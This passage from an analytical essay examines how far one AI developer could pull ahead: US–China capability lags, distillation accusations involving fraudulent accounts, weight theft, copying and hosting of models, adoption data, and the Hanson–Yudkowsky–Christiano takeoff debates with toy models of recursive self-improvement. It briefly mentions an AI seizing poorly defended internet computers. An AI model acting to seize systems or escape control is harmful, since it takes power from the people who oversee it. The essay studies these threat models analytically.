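All these lags measure how long ago the leader was at the follower's present level. *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, by scaling01, distinguishes this backward-looking lag from the time the follower will need to reach the leader's present level. On the general index, GLM-5.2 scored 152.7 in June 2026. The frontier had passed that score seven months earlier and was 8.6 points above it by June. If GLM's developer improved by 14 points a year, as the frontier has, it would gain those 8.6 points in a little over seven months. At half that rate, it would need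 about fifteen months. A backward-looking lag can therefore stay short for a while even as the follower falls further behind.

The size of a follower's computing budget is one reason it might fall further behind. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) estimates that in 2025 Anthropic spent more than ten times as much on computing power for research, training and running models as the Chinese companies MiniMax and Zhipu AI combined. The paper suggests that Chinese developers have stayed a fairly constant distance behind because the difference in computing power hasn't changed much. American companies are now building data centres on an enormous scale, while export controls limit China's access to advanced chips. Tang Jie, a co-founder of Zhipu, has said that the gap may be widening.

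### How a capability passes between developers

A company with a tenth of the leader's compute could not stay within months of the leader if it had to discover everything for itself. It can learn some things just by seeing what the leader has achieved. Once OpenAI had shown that reasoning models worked, for example, other developers knew that their own attempts were likely to succeed. Even knowing this much can help a company decide which experiments to run.

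Published work often includes an outline of the method. Google DeepMind announced AlphaFold 2, which predicts the shapes of proteins, before publishing the full details of how it worked. A small team of academics who knew only its general design built their own version, RoseTTAFold, within seven months. On one measure of accuracy, RoseTTAFold scored about 80%, against AlphaFold 2's 90%. The outline seems to have been enough for the team to reach most of AlphaFold 2's accuracy, but they still had to work out the architecture and training methods themselves.

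A company that copies an idea saves part of the cost of discovering it. It still needs data, experiments to find which version works, and its own training run, which might take three months while the leader keeps improving. Epoch AI points out that MiniMax and Zhipu use much more compute on experiments than on their final training runs, so they evidently still have to do most of the research even when they copy ideas. Leaders can also copy published ideas, such as DeepSeek's new methods for making models cheaper to train and run, which its richer rivals can use.

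People who change jobs take unpublished knowledge with them, such as which promising experiments failed. Richer companies can pay higher salaries to get this knowledge. Junior research scientists at OpenAI and Anthropic earn around $350,000 a year, roughly twice as much as their counterparts at DeepSeek, even after adjusting for the cost of living. Some researchers have moved from OpenAI to Mistral AI, a smaller French company, while others have moved from smaller organisations to larger ones. The old employer keeps its compute, its data and most of its staff, so one departure rarely gives a rival everything it needs.

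Anyone who downloads an open-weight model gets all its abilities at once, for little more than the cost of the computers to run it, and can train it further. But the weights don't include the training data, a record of the failed experiments or the skills needed to build the next model. Companies can also stop publishing. Mark Zuckerberg, the head of Meta, argued for open models in a July 2024 essay, but by early 2026 Meta was reportedly preparing a closed one. Baidu did the opposite and opened a model after DeepSeek's success. Alibaba publishes most of its models but keeps the best ones closed.

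Someone who stole a closed model's weights would gain the same abilities as someone who downloaded open weights. Theft is potentially the fastest way to erase a lead, since it could immediately bring a rival level with the leader. The thief would still need a great deal of compute to run the model widely or improve it, much as the Soviet Union still needed uranium after its spies obtained the design of the American bomb. If the thief couldn't improve the model, and the frontier kept rising by 14 points a year, it would be 8 points behind after seven months, about the average gap for open-weight models in early 2026.

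### Distillation

A company can also learn from a rival's model without seeing its weights, through distillation. A developer collects answers from a strong model (the teacher) and trains another model (the student) to produce similar ones. The term originally meant training the student on the probabilities the teacher gave to every possible output, but most people now also use it for training on finished answers. Developers often distil their own large models into smaller, cheaper ones.

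The student learns how the teacher handles the kinds of question in the collection, which can be small by the standards of AI training. DeepSeek used about 800,000 examples, or roughly 4 billion tokens (words or parts of words), to distill R1 into several smaller models. On GPQA, a set of difficult science questions, R1 scored 71.5%, a student with 32 billion weights scored 62.1%, and one with only 1.5 billion scored 33.8%. The students came closer to R1 on mathematics problems, where R1 scored 97.3%, the larger student 94.3%, and the smaller one 83.9%.

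Epoch AI estimates that distillation lets a company reach broadly similar ability with several times less compute, but probably not ten times less, though it admits the evidence is patchy. A distilled model may do well on the tests its developer had in mind and worse elsewhere, especially on tasks that require recalling many facts. Distillation alone is also unlikely to produce strong reasoning across many kinds of problem. To achieve that, a developer generally needs to do its own reinforcement learning, which requires software and practice problems.

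A developer that relied entirely on distillation to catch up would always remain behind, because the student model learns from a teacher model that already exists. A developer could still overtake the leader if it combined what it copied with its own discoveries, or if it spent the savings on a larger training run.

### The accusations against Chinese developers

Since February 2026, American companies have accused a growing number of Chinese developers of distilling their models without permission. Fortune (2026) reported the first large set of claims from Anthropic, which accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of generating more than 16 million exchanges with its Claude models through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. It attributed more than 3.4 million of these exchanges to Moonshot and said they focused on skills such as coding, data analysis and software tool use. Anthropic acknowledged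 that distillation is a common and legitimate method, but complained that the companies had broken its terms of service and its ban on use from certain regions.

Later accusations involved larger numbers. According to Lawfare's *America Won't Beat the Distillation Ecosystem*, Anthropic accused people affiliated with Alibaba of generating 28.8 million exchanges between 22 April and 5 June. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (September 2026) named seven Chinese laboratories and attributed more than 151 million exchanges between May and July to Alibaba alone, ThePrint reported. The two periods overlap, so the figures shouldn't be added together. If each exchange contained 10,000 tokens, the length Epoch AI assumed in a similar estimate for MiniMax, the 151 million exchanges would have given Alibaba about 1.5 trillion tokens, nearly four hundred times what DeepSeek needed to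 distil R1.

The fiercest dispute concerns Moonshot. *Trump tech official accuses China’s Moonshot AI of stealing from Anthropic* (Chow, 2026) reported that Michael Kratsios, a White House technology official, accused the company of large-scale distillation of Claude Fable 5, then Anthropic's most powerful model, to build Kimi K3. Later the same day, *AI experts blast US claims of ‘IP theft’ by Moonshot’s Kimi K3* (Shen, 2026) quoted researchers who objected that nobody had produced evidence. Some also pointed to Kimi K3's own technical innovations. On 30 September, OpenAI made a similar accusation against Moonshot (Ruberry, 2026, *OpenAI accuses top Chinese lab of distilling models*).

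IBTimes UK's *DeepSeek and Moonshot AI Accused of Copying GPT-6 Astra Capabilities* adds that OpenAI found related activity by more than 15,000 users and linked a core group of them to Moonshot. Moonshot has denied developing its models through distillation. In October, anonymous sources claimed that Moonshot and DeepSeek had relied heavily on OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra for their latest models. No independent party has published account records or training data that would settle these claims. The accusations mostly concern breaches of contract, which no court has examined.

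The dates limit how much these campaigns could explain. Anthropic released Fable 5 on 9 June and Moonshot released Kimi K3 on 16 July, so Moonshot had five weeks at most to collect answers from the public version and train on them. That might be long enough to improve a nearly finished model, but hardly long enough to build one. OpenAI dated the campaign against its own models to July, too late for much of the data to have gone into Kimi K3. Moonshot could have used earlier American models, and Anthropic accused it in February of doing so.

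The Decoder argues that Kimi K3's weak results on cyber tasks support the accusation. This is somewhat plausible, because the public versions of leading American models have safeguards against such requests, and a model can't learn from answers that another model refuses to give. But K3 would show the same weakness if its developer had simply put less effort into cyber skills. Similarities in style between models are weak evidence too. Some analysts have concluded from them that DeepSeek switched from training on OpenAI's outputs to training on Google's, while others suspect that Anthropic's models learned from DeepSeek's.

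How much distillation contributes to Chinese companies' progress matters more for takeoff than whether it broke a contract. If these companies keep up mainly by distilling American models, an American developer could lengthen its lead by refusing to sell access to its best model. This would do much less if they keep up mainly through their own research.

Anthropic says that new safeguards have cut the amount of data distillers collect from it by 90% to 99%, which may partly test how much Chinese companies rely on distillation. If the claim is accurate and the other leading developers do the same, Chinese models should fall further behind over the following year, unless distillation was never very important to them. But the anonymous sources also said that the Chinese companies had responded by moving to OpenAI's less protected models, so these conditions don't yet hold.

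### What release dates leave out

Leads on the index are measured between public releases, but developers have their models before the public does. OpenAI announced o3 on 20 December 2024 and released it on 16 April 2025. Its lead over Grok 4 was twelve weeks counted from o3's release, or more than six months counted from the announcement. The longer figure may overstate the lead, since OpenAI could have improved o3 before releasing it.

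Developers that are behind also delay releasing their models. Epoch AI mentions a rumour that Anthropic had reproduced the method behind o1 within about two weeks of its announcement, although Claude 3.7 Sonnet didn't come out until more than five months after o1-preview. Epoch adds that OpenAI had probably finished o1 some time before announcing it. If both are true, Anthropic copied the method faster than the gap between releases suggests, but OpenAI's lead was still longer than two weeks.

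The private lead is the public lead plus the time the leader held its model back, minus the time the follower held back its own. Suppose the follower releases a matching model four months after the leader. If the leader had waited five months before its release and the follower waited one, the private lead was

4 + 5 − 1 = 8 months.

If two developers waited equally long to release their models, the public and private leads would be the same, but ordinary differences in testing and marketing can shift the leads in the table by weeks in either direction. The error would be larger if the leader stopped releasing its best models while its rivals kept releasing theirs. The index would then show a close race, or even a change of leader, while the private gap widened.

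Epoch AI notes that leading developers could reserve their strongest models for themselves or for selected customers, which would also prevent followers from training their own models on the outputs of those models (distillation). Leaders have more reason to withhold their models as they become more valuable or more dangerous. Epoch AI already lists a Google DeepMind system for mathematical research, AI co-mathematician, as unreleased and has no index score for it.

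The index can make followers look closer to the leader than they are, because a model may match the leader's scores without being as useful. Cloutier and colleagues claim that nobody used DeepSeek-R1 for economically valuable work, although it trailed o1 by only three points on the index. They think Kimi K3 and GLM-5.3 can now do many of the coding tasks and longer assignments that customers pay Anthropic for. Their claim about R1 is surely exaggerated, but the difference between scores and usefulness matters in a takeoff. A follower that could match the leader on exam questions, but not on months of research, would be much less likely to catch up.

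## How copyable software differs from earlier technologies

Obtaining another developer's weights is a shortcut to catching up that earlier technologies did not offer. In 1800, a second steam engine cost nearly as much to build as the first, because the manufacturer had to pay for the metal and skilled labour again. A trained AI model is a file that can be copied without affecting the original. If it has a trillion weights of one byte each, a connection that carries ten gigabits a second can transfer it in about 13 minutes.

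Economists call something non-rival if one person's use of it leaves no less for others. Like software, the design of Watt's engine was non-rival. Any number of workshops could have followed the same drawings, so Watt relied on a patent to stop them. Yudkowsky drew a similar distinction in a comment included in *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (2013). He wrote that several actors can use one good design unless patents prevent it, but that an AI that took over poorly defended computers on the internet might then defend them against other AIs.

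Copyable software differs from earlier technologies in how much of the finished product is non-rival, meaning that one party's use doesn't prevent another's. Drawings of an engine didn't include the iron, the coal or much of the mechanic's skill, whereas a model's weights contain everything it learned in training. Running the model still requires computing power, which is as rival as iron because a chip that is busy with one company's work can't do another's at the same time.

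### How many copies one developer could run

A developer that has just finished training a model already has a large number of machines on which to run it. Some round, invented numbers give an idea of how many copies they could support. Suppose training took 10²⁶ operations over 100 days. The machines then performed

10²⁶ ÷ (100 × 86,400) ≈ 1.2 × 10¹⁹ operations a second.

A model needs roughly two operations per token for each weight it uses. If it uses 100 billion weights, each token takes 2 × 10¹¹ operations. The machines that trained the model could generate about 58 million tokens a second if they ran at the same speed as in training, enough for about 1.2 million copies writing 50 tokens a second each. A "copy" here is one running instance of the model with its own task, and many instances can share one set of weights in a computer's memory.

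This count is too high, because machines generate text less efficiently than they train. During training the text already exists, so they can process thousands of tokens at once. When a model writes, it must finish each token before starting the next, and the chips spend much of their time fetching weights from memory. Operators recover part of the loss by running many copies together, so that each fetch serves them all. If generation still reached only a tenth of the training speed, the machines could run about 116,000 copies, or about 12,000 if the model used ten times as many weights per token.

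It is hard to say how many human workers 116,000 copies would equal. They could work day and night, matching the weekly hours of about 490,000 people with 40-hour jobs. At 50 tokens a second, each would also write far faster than any person. But a copy may need thousands of words of reasoning to reach a conclusion that an expert sees immediately. Copies of one model also tend to make the same mistakes, so asking a thousand of them to check a result may be little better than asking one.

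### Copies for a rival and copies for the owner

A rival with a stolen model and a working data centre could run the model within days, whereas Soviet engineers with the American bomb design still had to find uranium. But a rival with a tenth of the leader's machines could run only about 12,000 copies, compared with the leader's 116,000.

Hanson listed leaks of information among the factors that keep competitors close together. He thought farming and industry had left competitors much less unequal than some earlier innovations had, mainly because information had become leakier, partly through shared standards. On this reasoning, a technology that people can copy in full should leave them more equal still. But a rival could learn about steam engines a little at a time, by inspecting one or hiring someone who had built one. The weights of a model usually either leak completely or not at all,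 and a developer with good security can sell access to a model for years without letting anyone see them. (Distillation is a partial exception.)

As long as a model's weights stay private, copying helps the owner. A company with 1,000 researchers that expanded its staff by 50% a year would need nearly twelve years to reach 116,000, and would have to train the new people as they arrived. Copies of a model have the same training and can start work on the day the model is finished. An AI developer that wanted 10,000 more copies would mainly have to find the compute.

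In 2008 Hanson imagined a company called UberTool, whose tools help improve one another. It would keep the main improvements for itself until its costs were low enough to take over most industries. Hanson doubted this would work. The closest real case he knew of was Douglas Engelbart, who saw in 1962 that computers could help people build better computer tools. In 1968 Engelbart's team demonstrated the mouse, hypertext and video conferencing, but it lost most of its funding in the early 1970s and dispersed. Hanson's explanation was that good tools need thousands of small insights, which usually come from a large community of builders and users.

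A developer with 116,000 copies would have the large community of builders that Engelbart lacked, but not the same variety of users. Copies that all test a tool inside one company would miss many of the problems that a hospital or a shipping firm would find in a week. Yudkowsky instead thought Engelbart failed because Engelbart's tools did little to improve the minds of the people using them. He thought success depended on how quickly a competitor's output becomes an input to its next round of work.

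Each copy that does research uses compute that its owner could otherwise use to serve paying customers or train the next model. So copying favours a local takeoff if the weights stay with one developer that has plenty of compute, and a shared takeoff if the weights reach several developers with similar amounts of compute.

### One upgrade for every customer

Most customers of the leading developers never handle model weights. They send requests over the internet to computers that the developer runs or rents. When the developer replaces a model, every customer's next request can go to the new one. Factory owners switching to electric motors, by contrast, had to buy and install them one building at a time.

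In the five-developer example, the average ability across developers rises only from 10 to 28 on the day the first developer leaps from 10 to 100. But if the leader hosts its system and all customers can switch to it that day, the ability available to them rises from 10 to 100. The other four leaps, over the following year, give customers more choice and perhaps lower prices, but no new ability.

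The leader might not have enough machines for this. In *Firm Data on AI*, Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues (2026) surveyed nearly 6,000 senior executives in four countries and found that they used AI for an average of 1.5 hours a week. If every customer used one copy for that long, and demand was even throughout the week, 116,000 copies could serve about 13 million people. They could serve far fewer if everyone worked the same office hours, or if customers gave the model overnight tasks.

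Hosting also gives customers a model's abilities while leaving the developer in control. The developer can keep a better model for its own use, or withdraw a model from all its customers as quickly as it released it. Withdrawal would set back every customer who depended on the model at the same time. By contrast, a factory owner who bought a steam engine could keep using it whatever happened to the maker.

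In their newsletter, AI as Normal Technology, the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor agree that new AI abilities now reach users instantly. They contrast this with the internet in the 1990s, which people took up gradually as computers got cheaper, connections got faster and more websites appeared. But they insist that releasing an ability to people doesn't mean they will adopt it. Almost a year after OpenAI added reasoning models to ChatGPT, fewer than 1% of users used them on any given day.

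A later development also complicates their example. Narayanan and Kapoor report that use of reasoning models rose dramatically after OpenAI began, with GPT-5, to choose automatically when to use one. As they say, access alone had not changed people's habits, but one update to a hosted product did, whereas makers of electric motors could not reorganize their customers' factories overnight.

### How quickly American firms are adopting AI

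Every two weeks, the US Census Bureau asks a sample of firms with employees whether they used AI in the previous two weeks. According to Kent Applied's *Healthcare's AI use, every two weeks*, which tabulates the results, the share of firms using AI in some part of the business rose from 17.3% in mid-November 2025 to 24.6% in early October 2026, or about 8 percentage points a year.

The S-curve formula for the spread of a technology gives a rough projection from the two percentages. They make *k* about 0.50, which would take adoption from 10% to 90% in just under nine years, compared with ten for the imaginary industries in the earlier example. If the curve held, half of American firms would be using AI by about the end of 2028 and 90% by the spring of 2033. This is quick by historical standards, but much slower than the pace at which leading developers overtake one another, which is a matter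 of weeks.

Eleven months of data are a weak basis for a forecast, and people have misread this survey before. After a release in November 2025, Mint's *Investors expect AI use to soar. That’s not happening* reported that adoption had fallen sharply at the largest businesses. Less than a year later, about 41% of firms with at least 250 employees were using AI, the highest rate of any size group. *The U.S. Census Bureau and “Super Intelligence”* (Willison, 2026) explains that these figures are not comparable because the Census Bureau had changed its question. Until November 2025, the Bureau asked about AI "in producing goods or services", which left out uses such as drafting emails. About 12% of large firms said yes to that question in September 2025. In October 2026, after an executive order, the Bureau changed the wording again to "Super Intelligence or SI". This seems to have made little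 difference so far, since 25.0% of all firms said yes in the survey covering late October.

Adoption also varies by industry. In May 2026 it was 39.7% in the information sector, 33.9% in finance and insurance, and around 14% in retail, according to the U.S. Census Bureau's *Large Firms With at Least 20 Employees Biggest AI Users* (2026). As in the example with five industries, these differences could hide rapid changes within each industry.

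Other surveys give much higher figures. Allen's *Monitoring AI Adoption in the US Economy* (2026) compares the 18% of firms that had adopted AI by the end of 2025 with the 41% of individuals who reported using generative AI for work that November. The Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *How fast are individuals and firms adopting AI and related technologies?* reports that 62% of Americans said they used it at work or at home in May 2026. Yotzov and colleagues found that 69% of the firms they surveyed used AI. Much of the difference comes from who answers and what counts as use. The Census Bureau's main figure gives a shop with three employees the same weight as a bank with 100,000, and some people use AI at work even though their employer hasn't adopted it.

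*The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* reports that 18% of firms used AI in at least one business function between November 2025 and January 2026. Weighted by employment, the figure was 32%. Of the firms that had adopted AI, 57% used it in three functions or fewer, most often in sales and marketing. Comin and Mestieri's distinction between late adoption and light use applies here too, because a firm that reports using AI may have changed very little.

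AI has had little effect on output. Yotzov and colleagues surveyed executives, and nine in ten said AI had not affected their firm's productivity or employment over the previous three years. On average, the executives expected AI to raise productivity by 1.4% over the next three years, or just under half a percentage point a year. Steam added 0.38 points a year to British growth at its peak, so they expected AI's effect to be similar in size to that of an ordinary general-purpose technology. However, the survey dates from early 2026 at the latest, and AI has improved a good deal since.

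### Code written and software released

Rapid adoption should show results first in software, since programmers were among the earliest heavy users of AI. In *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) studied more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a website where programmers store and share code. They compared each developer who adopted an AI tool with a similarly active one in the same week a year earlier. They avoided comparisons within the same year because many people who appear not to use AI may be using it privately.

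The gain shrank at each stage between writing code and publishing software. Developers who had adopted all three generations of tools, from autocomplete to agents that work unsupervised, wrote about 17 times as many lines of code. They made 2.8 times as many commits (bundles of related changes), worked on 1.5 times as many projects, and published 1.3 times as many releases. Three of the four app marketplaces in the study had more new apps, but total use of new apps in the first three months after launch did not rise. A larger share of new apps failed to find even a modest audience.

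Demirer and colleagues attribute this to the work that people still do, such as reviewing code and preparing releases. They estimate an elasticity of substitution of 0.25 between AI's output and human effort at the next stage. This number measures how easily one input can replace another, and at zero, more of one is useless without more of the other. Suppose there are just two inputs, code *A* and human review *H*, with equal weight and both starting at 1. Output is then

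(½*A*⁻³ + ½*H*⁻³)^(−1/3).

Doubling the code raises output by 21%, and multiplying it by ten raises output by 26%, which is about the most that any amount of code could add. But if human review (*H*) doubles along with the code (*A*), output doubles. AI that could reliably review its own code would therefore remove this limit, at least until some other task held up the work.

*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) studied a mid-sized company that set out in mid-2025 to double the number of code changes each engineer completed. Review became the difficulty there too. Ordering staff to use AI does not give reviewers more time.

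Demirer and colleagues could measure quality only indirectly, and they relied mostly on public projects, which exclude software that companies write for their own use. This is a serious gap for studying takeoff, because an AGI developer's training software and experiments are mostly private. Internal software also doesn't need to attract users in an app store.

### Normal technology and its first users

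Narayanan and Kapoor's explanation for slow adoption holds even if AI keeps improving. According to the law review site Jotwell, they distinguish invention, innovation and diffusion. Building a better language model is invention, using it to make a legal research tool is innovation, and persuading law firms to adopt the tool is diffusion. Each stage has its own delays, and faster invention does little to speed up diffusion. Air traffic control, for example, still runs on mid-twentieth-century technology, even though the drawbacks are obvious.

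They also doubt that AI could escape these limits by improving itself, because the limits are outside the AI system. A better model can't make a regulator approve a drug sooner or get a hospital to reorganise its wards. They add that AI often speeds up tasks that weren't causing the delay, because earlier technologies had already made those tasks efficient.

Many AI researchers also seem to expect a long delay between machines becoming able to do all human work and businesses using them to do it. In a 2023 survey that Sarma and colleagues discuss, the median forecast for machines that outperform people at every task was 2047. The median for the full automation of labour, which also requires businesses to deploy the machines, was 2116. Wording may explain part of the 69-year gap, since different framings of the same question shifted answers by ten to fifteen years.

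Others think AI is spreading unusually fast. Epoch AI's *After the ChatGPT Moment* notes that ChatGPT reached 100 million users within two months, years faster than Instagram or Netflix. Narayanan and Kapoor object that Instagram wasn't very useful until a user's friends had joined, and that Netflix required a subscription. They add that ChatGPT had apparently reached only 200 million users a year later. In a study that Narayanan cites in his slides on *AI as Normal Technology*, 40% of American adults used generative AI, but for only 0.5 to 3.5% of working hours.

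AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* argues that the most aggressive adopters, rather than the most cautious, will set the pace. It gives the example of medicine, where hospitals have been slow to adopt specialised software that predicts sepsis, but 76% of doctors in one study used ChatGPT for clinical decisions, often without their hospital having decided to adopt it. Narayanan and Kapoor prefer an American Medical Association survey, in which about 12% of doctors had asked a chatbot for a second opinion on a diagnosis in 2024, up from 11% the year before. The two surveys evidently measured different things, and neither shows how much medical care has changed.

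The reply's better argument is about AI developers, who are the first to use their own models. They know the technology well, and few regulations stop them from using a new model the day it works. AI Futures Project expects adoption inside these companies to improve AI rapidly, regardless of how quickly hospitals and retailers adopt it. It accepts that factories will change more slowly, especially where they need robots and new equipment.

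Some evidence suggests that AI companies use AI heavily in their own work. Epoch AI examined 7,524 changes that about 500 contributors made to the public code of Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, between April 2025 and June 2026. On a small but growing share of contributors' workdays, one person's output would have taken an experienced engineer without AI more than 24 hours. Three AI models estimated these times, and code is only one part of AI research, so the study can't show how much faster the research itself went.

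Hanson's point about Engelbart is a problem for this reply. Second Thoughts' *Lab vs. Life* asks whether a company can develop AGI in isolation. If a model needs experience in real businesses to learn their work, developers will have to wait for those businesses to adopt it, and slow adoption will delay the takeoff as well as its effects. If practice problems and the developers' own projects provide enough experience, a takeoff could be well under way before the Census Bureau's figures showed anything unusual.

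Narayanan and Kapoor make a good case about the economy, and the 2026 figures mostly support it. But it is much less informative about how far one developer could pull ahead in its own laboratory, where the obstacles they describe are weakest. They concede that their whole thesis is more likely to be wrong if AI starts improving itself.

### Where the historical comparisons hold

The last column of the table gives the outcome that each feature would favour if everything else stayed the same.

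| Feature | Earlier technologies | AI in 2026 | Does the comparison hold? | Outcome it favours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Making another unit | Nearly as expensive as the first | Almost free to copy, but needs compute to run | Only for compute | Local if one developer has most of the compute, shared if several have similar amounts |
| Obtaining a rival's design | Follower still has to build the product | Weights give the full ability at once | No | Shared |
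| Matching a rival without its design | Often takes years | Needs research and a training run, usually months | Yes, with shorter delays | Several separate jumps |
| Adding skilled workers | Years of hiring and training | Copies start when training ends | No | Local, while the weights stay private |
| Delivering an improvement to customers | One purchase and installation at a time | A hosted update can reach all of them in a day | No | One jump for all customers, with control staying local |
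| Adoption by ordinary firms | Decades | About a quarter of US firms, often for only a few functions | Largely, though AI may be faster | Gradual change in the economy |
| Work needed to benefit from it | New factory layouts and new skills | Human review, new routines and approvals | Yes, while people do this work | Gradual change in the economy |
| First users | Mostly customers in other industries | AI developers themselves | No | Local, if their own use speeds up research enough |

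## Whether automated AI research widens a lead

Unlike a steam engine, an AI model can help build its successor. If better models speed up research enough, a developer with a lead of a few weeks might end up far ahead of its rivals. The lead would matter much less if research got harder as fast as the models improved, or if rivals quickly learned whatever the leader discovered. People debated this long before AI could do any research, and economists have recently begun to estimate the size of the effect.

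### Self-improvement inside one project

When Hanson and Yudkowsky debated takeoff in 2008, Yudkowsky expected a single AI to get far ahead of everything else within weeks or even hours, because an AI could change the way it thinks. People used the brains that natural selection produced to develop science, but scientists still have much the same brains as people did ten thousand years ago. An AI that worked out a better way to store memories could start using it at once, and would tackle the next problem with a better memory.

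Yudkowsky explained the difference with a bond that pays $10 a year. The total interest received grows linearly if the investor spends it (d*y*/d*t* = *m*), but exponentially if the investor uses it to buy more bonds (d*y*/d*t* = *my*). Human knowledge has already grown roughly exponentially, although brains hardly changed. Yudkowsky thought that if knowledge could also improve the brain, growth would be faster than exponential.

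Yudkowsky did not think every self-improving program would take off. A program that optimises code can optimise itself once, gain perhaps 50% in speed, and never improve again. EURISKO, a program from the 1980s that revised its own rules of thumb, also ran out of improvements. He compared self-improvement to a nuclear chain reaction, which dies out if each neutron leads to an average of 0.9994 new neutrons and grows if it leads to 1.0006. He expected a self-improving AI either to stall or to explode, because growth at a pace people could follow would require diminishing returns of exactly the right strength.

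Speed alone would not keep one project's gains from spreading to its rivals. Yudkowsky thought the gains would stay with the project that made them because the AI projects of 2008 had incompatible designs, so one program could not use improvements to another's code. He also thought that an AI able to adapt a rival's improvements would already understand AI well enough to improve itself, so the takeoff would begin before AIs commonly traded improvements.

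Hanson's main doubt was about speed. He saw nothing in past growth or in AI research to suggest that an AI's ability would double every hour, a rate that would leave its rivals no time to react. He also expected AI, like Engelbart's tools, to need many small insights. In a second debate in 2011, he imagined a team and its rivals each having thirty insights that the other lacked. Insights would leak in both directions, so neither side would get far ahead. If only one insight mattered, a single team might well have it to itself for a time.

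Hanson compared intelligence to whatever makes New York a good city, which is thousands of little things. Yudkowsky compared it to a car, a machine with a particular design that does a particular job. They agreed that a faster takeoff would be more local if all other speeds stayed the same. Hanson later wrote that the key issue was the size and power of the undiscovered insights into the design of minds.

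### Weaker systems first

In 2018 Christiano made a case for gradual takeoff that did not depend on Hanson's picture of intelligence. *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds*, a post on Astral Codex Ten, summarises his later argument with Yudkowsky and adds that Christiano still saw about a one-in-three chance of a fast takeoff. Christiano argues that before anyone has an AI that is great at improving AI, somebody will have one that is mediocre at it, and before that one that helps a little. The post argues that if AI has already reduced the human work each breakthrough requires to a thousandth of an hour, reducing it to zero makes little difference.

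Yudkowsky replied that a feedback loop can behave very differently on either side of a threshold, even when the underlying system changes gradually. The mediocre AI might come five years before the great one, or five days before. He also cited human evolution, since only humans built nuclear reactors even though chimpanzees are close relatives with similar brains.

Christiano answered that evolution had not been selecting chimpanzees for science or technology, so simple changes could have made them much better at both. AI companies want useful abilities and will look for every easy gain, so fewer large ones will be left to find by chance. The post compares evolution to a company that makes excellent products but goes years without setting up a sales department. Yudkowsky partly accepted this but did not think it showed that progress towards general intelligence would be smooth.

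Christiano's argument implies that when the first AGI arrived, rivals and customers would already have systems nearly as good. The first AGI would have an advantage over those systems, not over unaided people, which makes a local takeoff harder. A local takeoff would still be possible, because a company's small initial advantage could become large within a year.

### What later progress bore out

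Hanson was right that AI developers would share designs and improvements. Nearly all leading language models now use the same basic design, the transformer, and an improvement that works in one company's model often works in another's. Rivals matched OpenAI's first reasoning model within months. However, human researchers made these discoveries, and most of them published papers, changed jobs or sold access to the results. Nobody has yet seen how improvements spread when an AI finds them and its owner keeps them secret.

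Hanson was also closer to the truth about computing power. In 2011 Yudkowsky expected the critical breakthrough to be a prototype running on a 2 GHz processor, roughly the speed of a laptop at the time. Hanson expected the abilities of future AI to come mainly from vast stores of knowledge and from computing power. The compute used to train machine-learning models has doubled about every six months since the early 2010s.

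Yudkowsky predicted more accurately how AI would get its knowledge. Hanson admired Cyc, a project in which people entered facts about the world into a database by hand. Yudkowsky called it hopeless, and language models have since learned far more than Cyc by training on text. Hanson also thought that scanned and simulated human brains would probably come before other kinds of advanced AI, but brain simulation remains distant. Yudkowsky doubted that anyone could build an AI that had human-like skill at biology research but could not learn many other jobs, and today's leading systems are general.

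It is still disputed whether AI progress comes mainly from a few large insights or from many small ones. The transformer, a simple idea with enormous consequences, supports Yudkowsky's case for large insights, but developers have since added many refinements and much more compute, which is evidence for Hanson's view.

Christiano was right that weaker systems would come first. Programmers used autocomplete before they used agents that work for hours, and investment grew enormously in the meantime. His more distinctive prediction, that world output would double within four years before it doubled within one, remains untested because AI has barely affected output. Yudkowsky had argued that regulation would keep moderately capable AI out of much of the economy, which would explain a weak effect. A complaint in the Astral Codex Ten post is that his forecast and Christiano's look much the same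 until shortly before the end.

### Two developers three months apart

A steady lead in time can become a growing lead in ability. In a simple model, two developers follow the same path, with the second always three months behind. If ability doubles every year, the leader is always 2^(3/12) ≈ 1.19 times as able as the follower, so the difference between them grows even though the ratio stays the same.

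Now suppose that ability speeds up its own growth, so that after *t* months the leader's ability is

1 / (1 − *t*/18).

This reaches 2 in month 9, 4 in the middle of month 14 and 8 late in month 16, with each doubling taking half as long as the last. The follower is at the point where the leader was three months earlier, so the ratio of their abilities is

(21 − *t*) / (18 − *t*).

| Month | Leader | Follower | Ratio | Ratio with leakage | Ratio with a ceiling of 10 |
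|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0.86 | 1.17 | 1.17 | 1.17 |
| 12 | 3 | 2 | 1.5 | 1.13 | 1.5 |
| 15 | 6 | 3 | 2 | 1.18 | 2 |
| 17 | 18 | 4.5 | 4 | 1.42 | 2.2 |

The lead is three months in every row of the table, so the ratio grows only because the leader gets more done in three months than it used to. At month 18 the formula gives infinite ability, so it must fail at some point before then.

The leakage column shows the case where the follower learns from the leader, halving the follower's delay every six months. The delay is then *L* = 3 × 2^(−*t*/6) months, and the ratio is 1 + *L*/(18 − *t*). By month 15 the follower is only 16 days behind, yet the ratio is about the same as at the start. It then rises because leakage shortens the delay at a fixed rate while progress accelerates.

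To hold the ratio at 1.17, the delay would have to halve every time the leader's ability doubled, falling to about two weeks in month 15 and five days in month 17. People who change employers don't spread ideas that quickly. A follower might shorten the delay that much if its own AI could work out the leader's methods from the leader's products, or if somebody stole the leader's weights.

A ceiling on ability would instead give the follower a chance to catch up. Suppose no AI can exceed an ability of 10 on the available hardware. The leader gets there just after month 16, when the follower is at 3.75, so the ratio of their abilities peaks at about 2.7. It then falls to 1 over the next three months, unless the leader has used its advantage to stop the follower. With a ceiling of 100, the ratio would peak at nearly 18, but the follower would still need only three months to catch up.

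Diminishing returns also narrow the relative gap. If ability rises by the same amount every month from zero, the ratio between a leader and a follower three months behind falls from 2 in month 6 to 1.33 in month 12 and 1.11 in month 30. Yudkowsky applied this reasoning to evolution. Millions of species are poisonous and none has far better poison than all the others, whereas humans have no close competitor in intelligence. He inferred that returns to better brains had not diminished. Hanson thought the human lead came from language and culture, which let people accumulate each other's discoveries, and did not require a radically better brain.

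### Returns to software research

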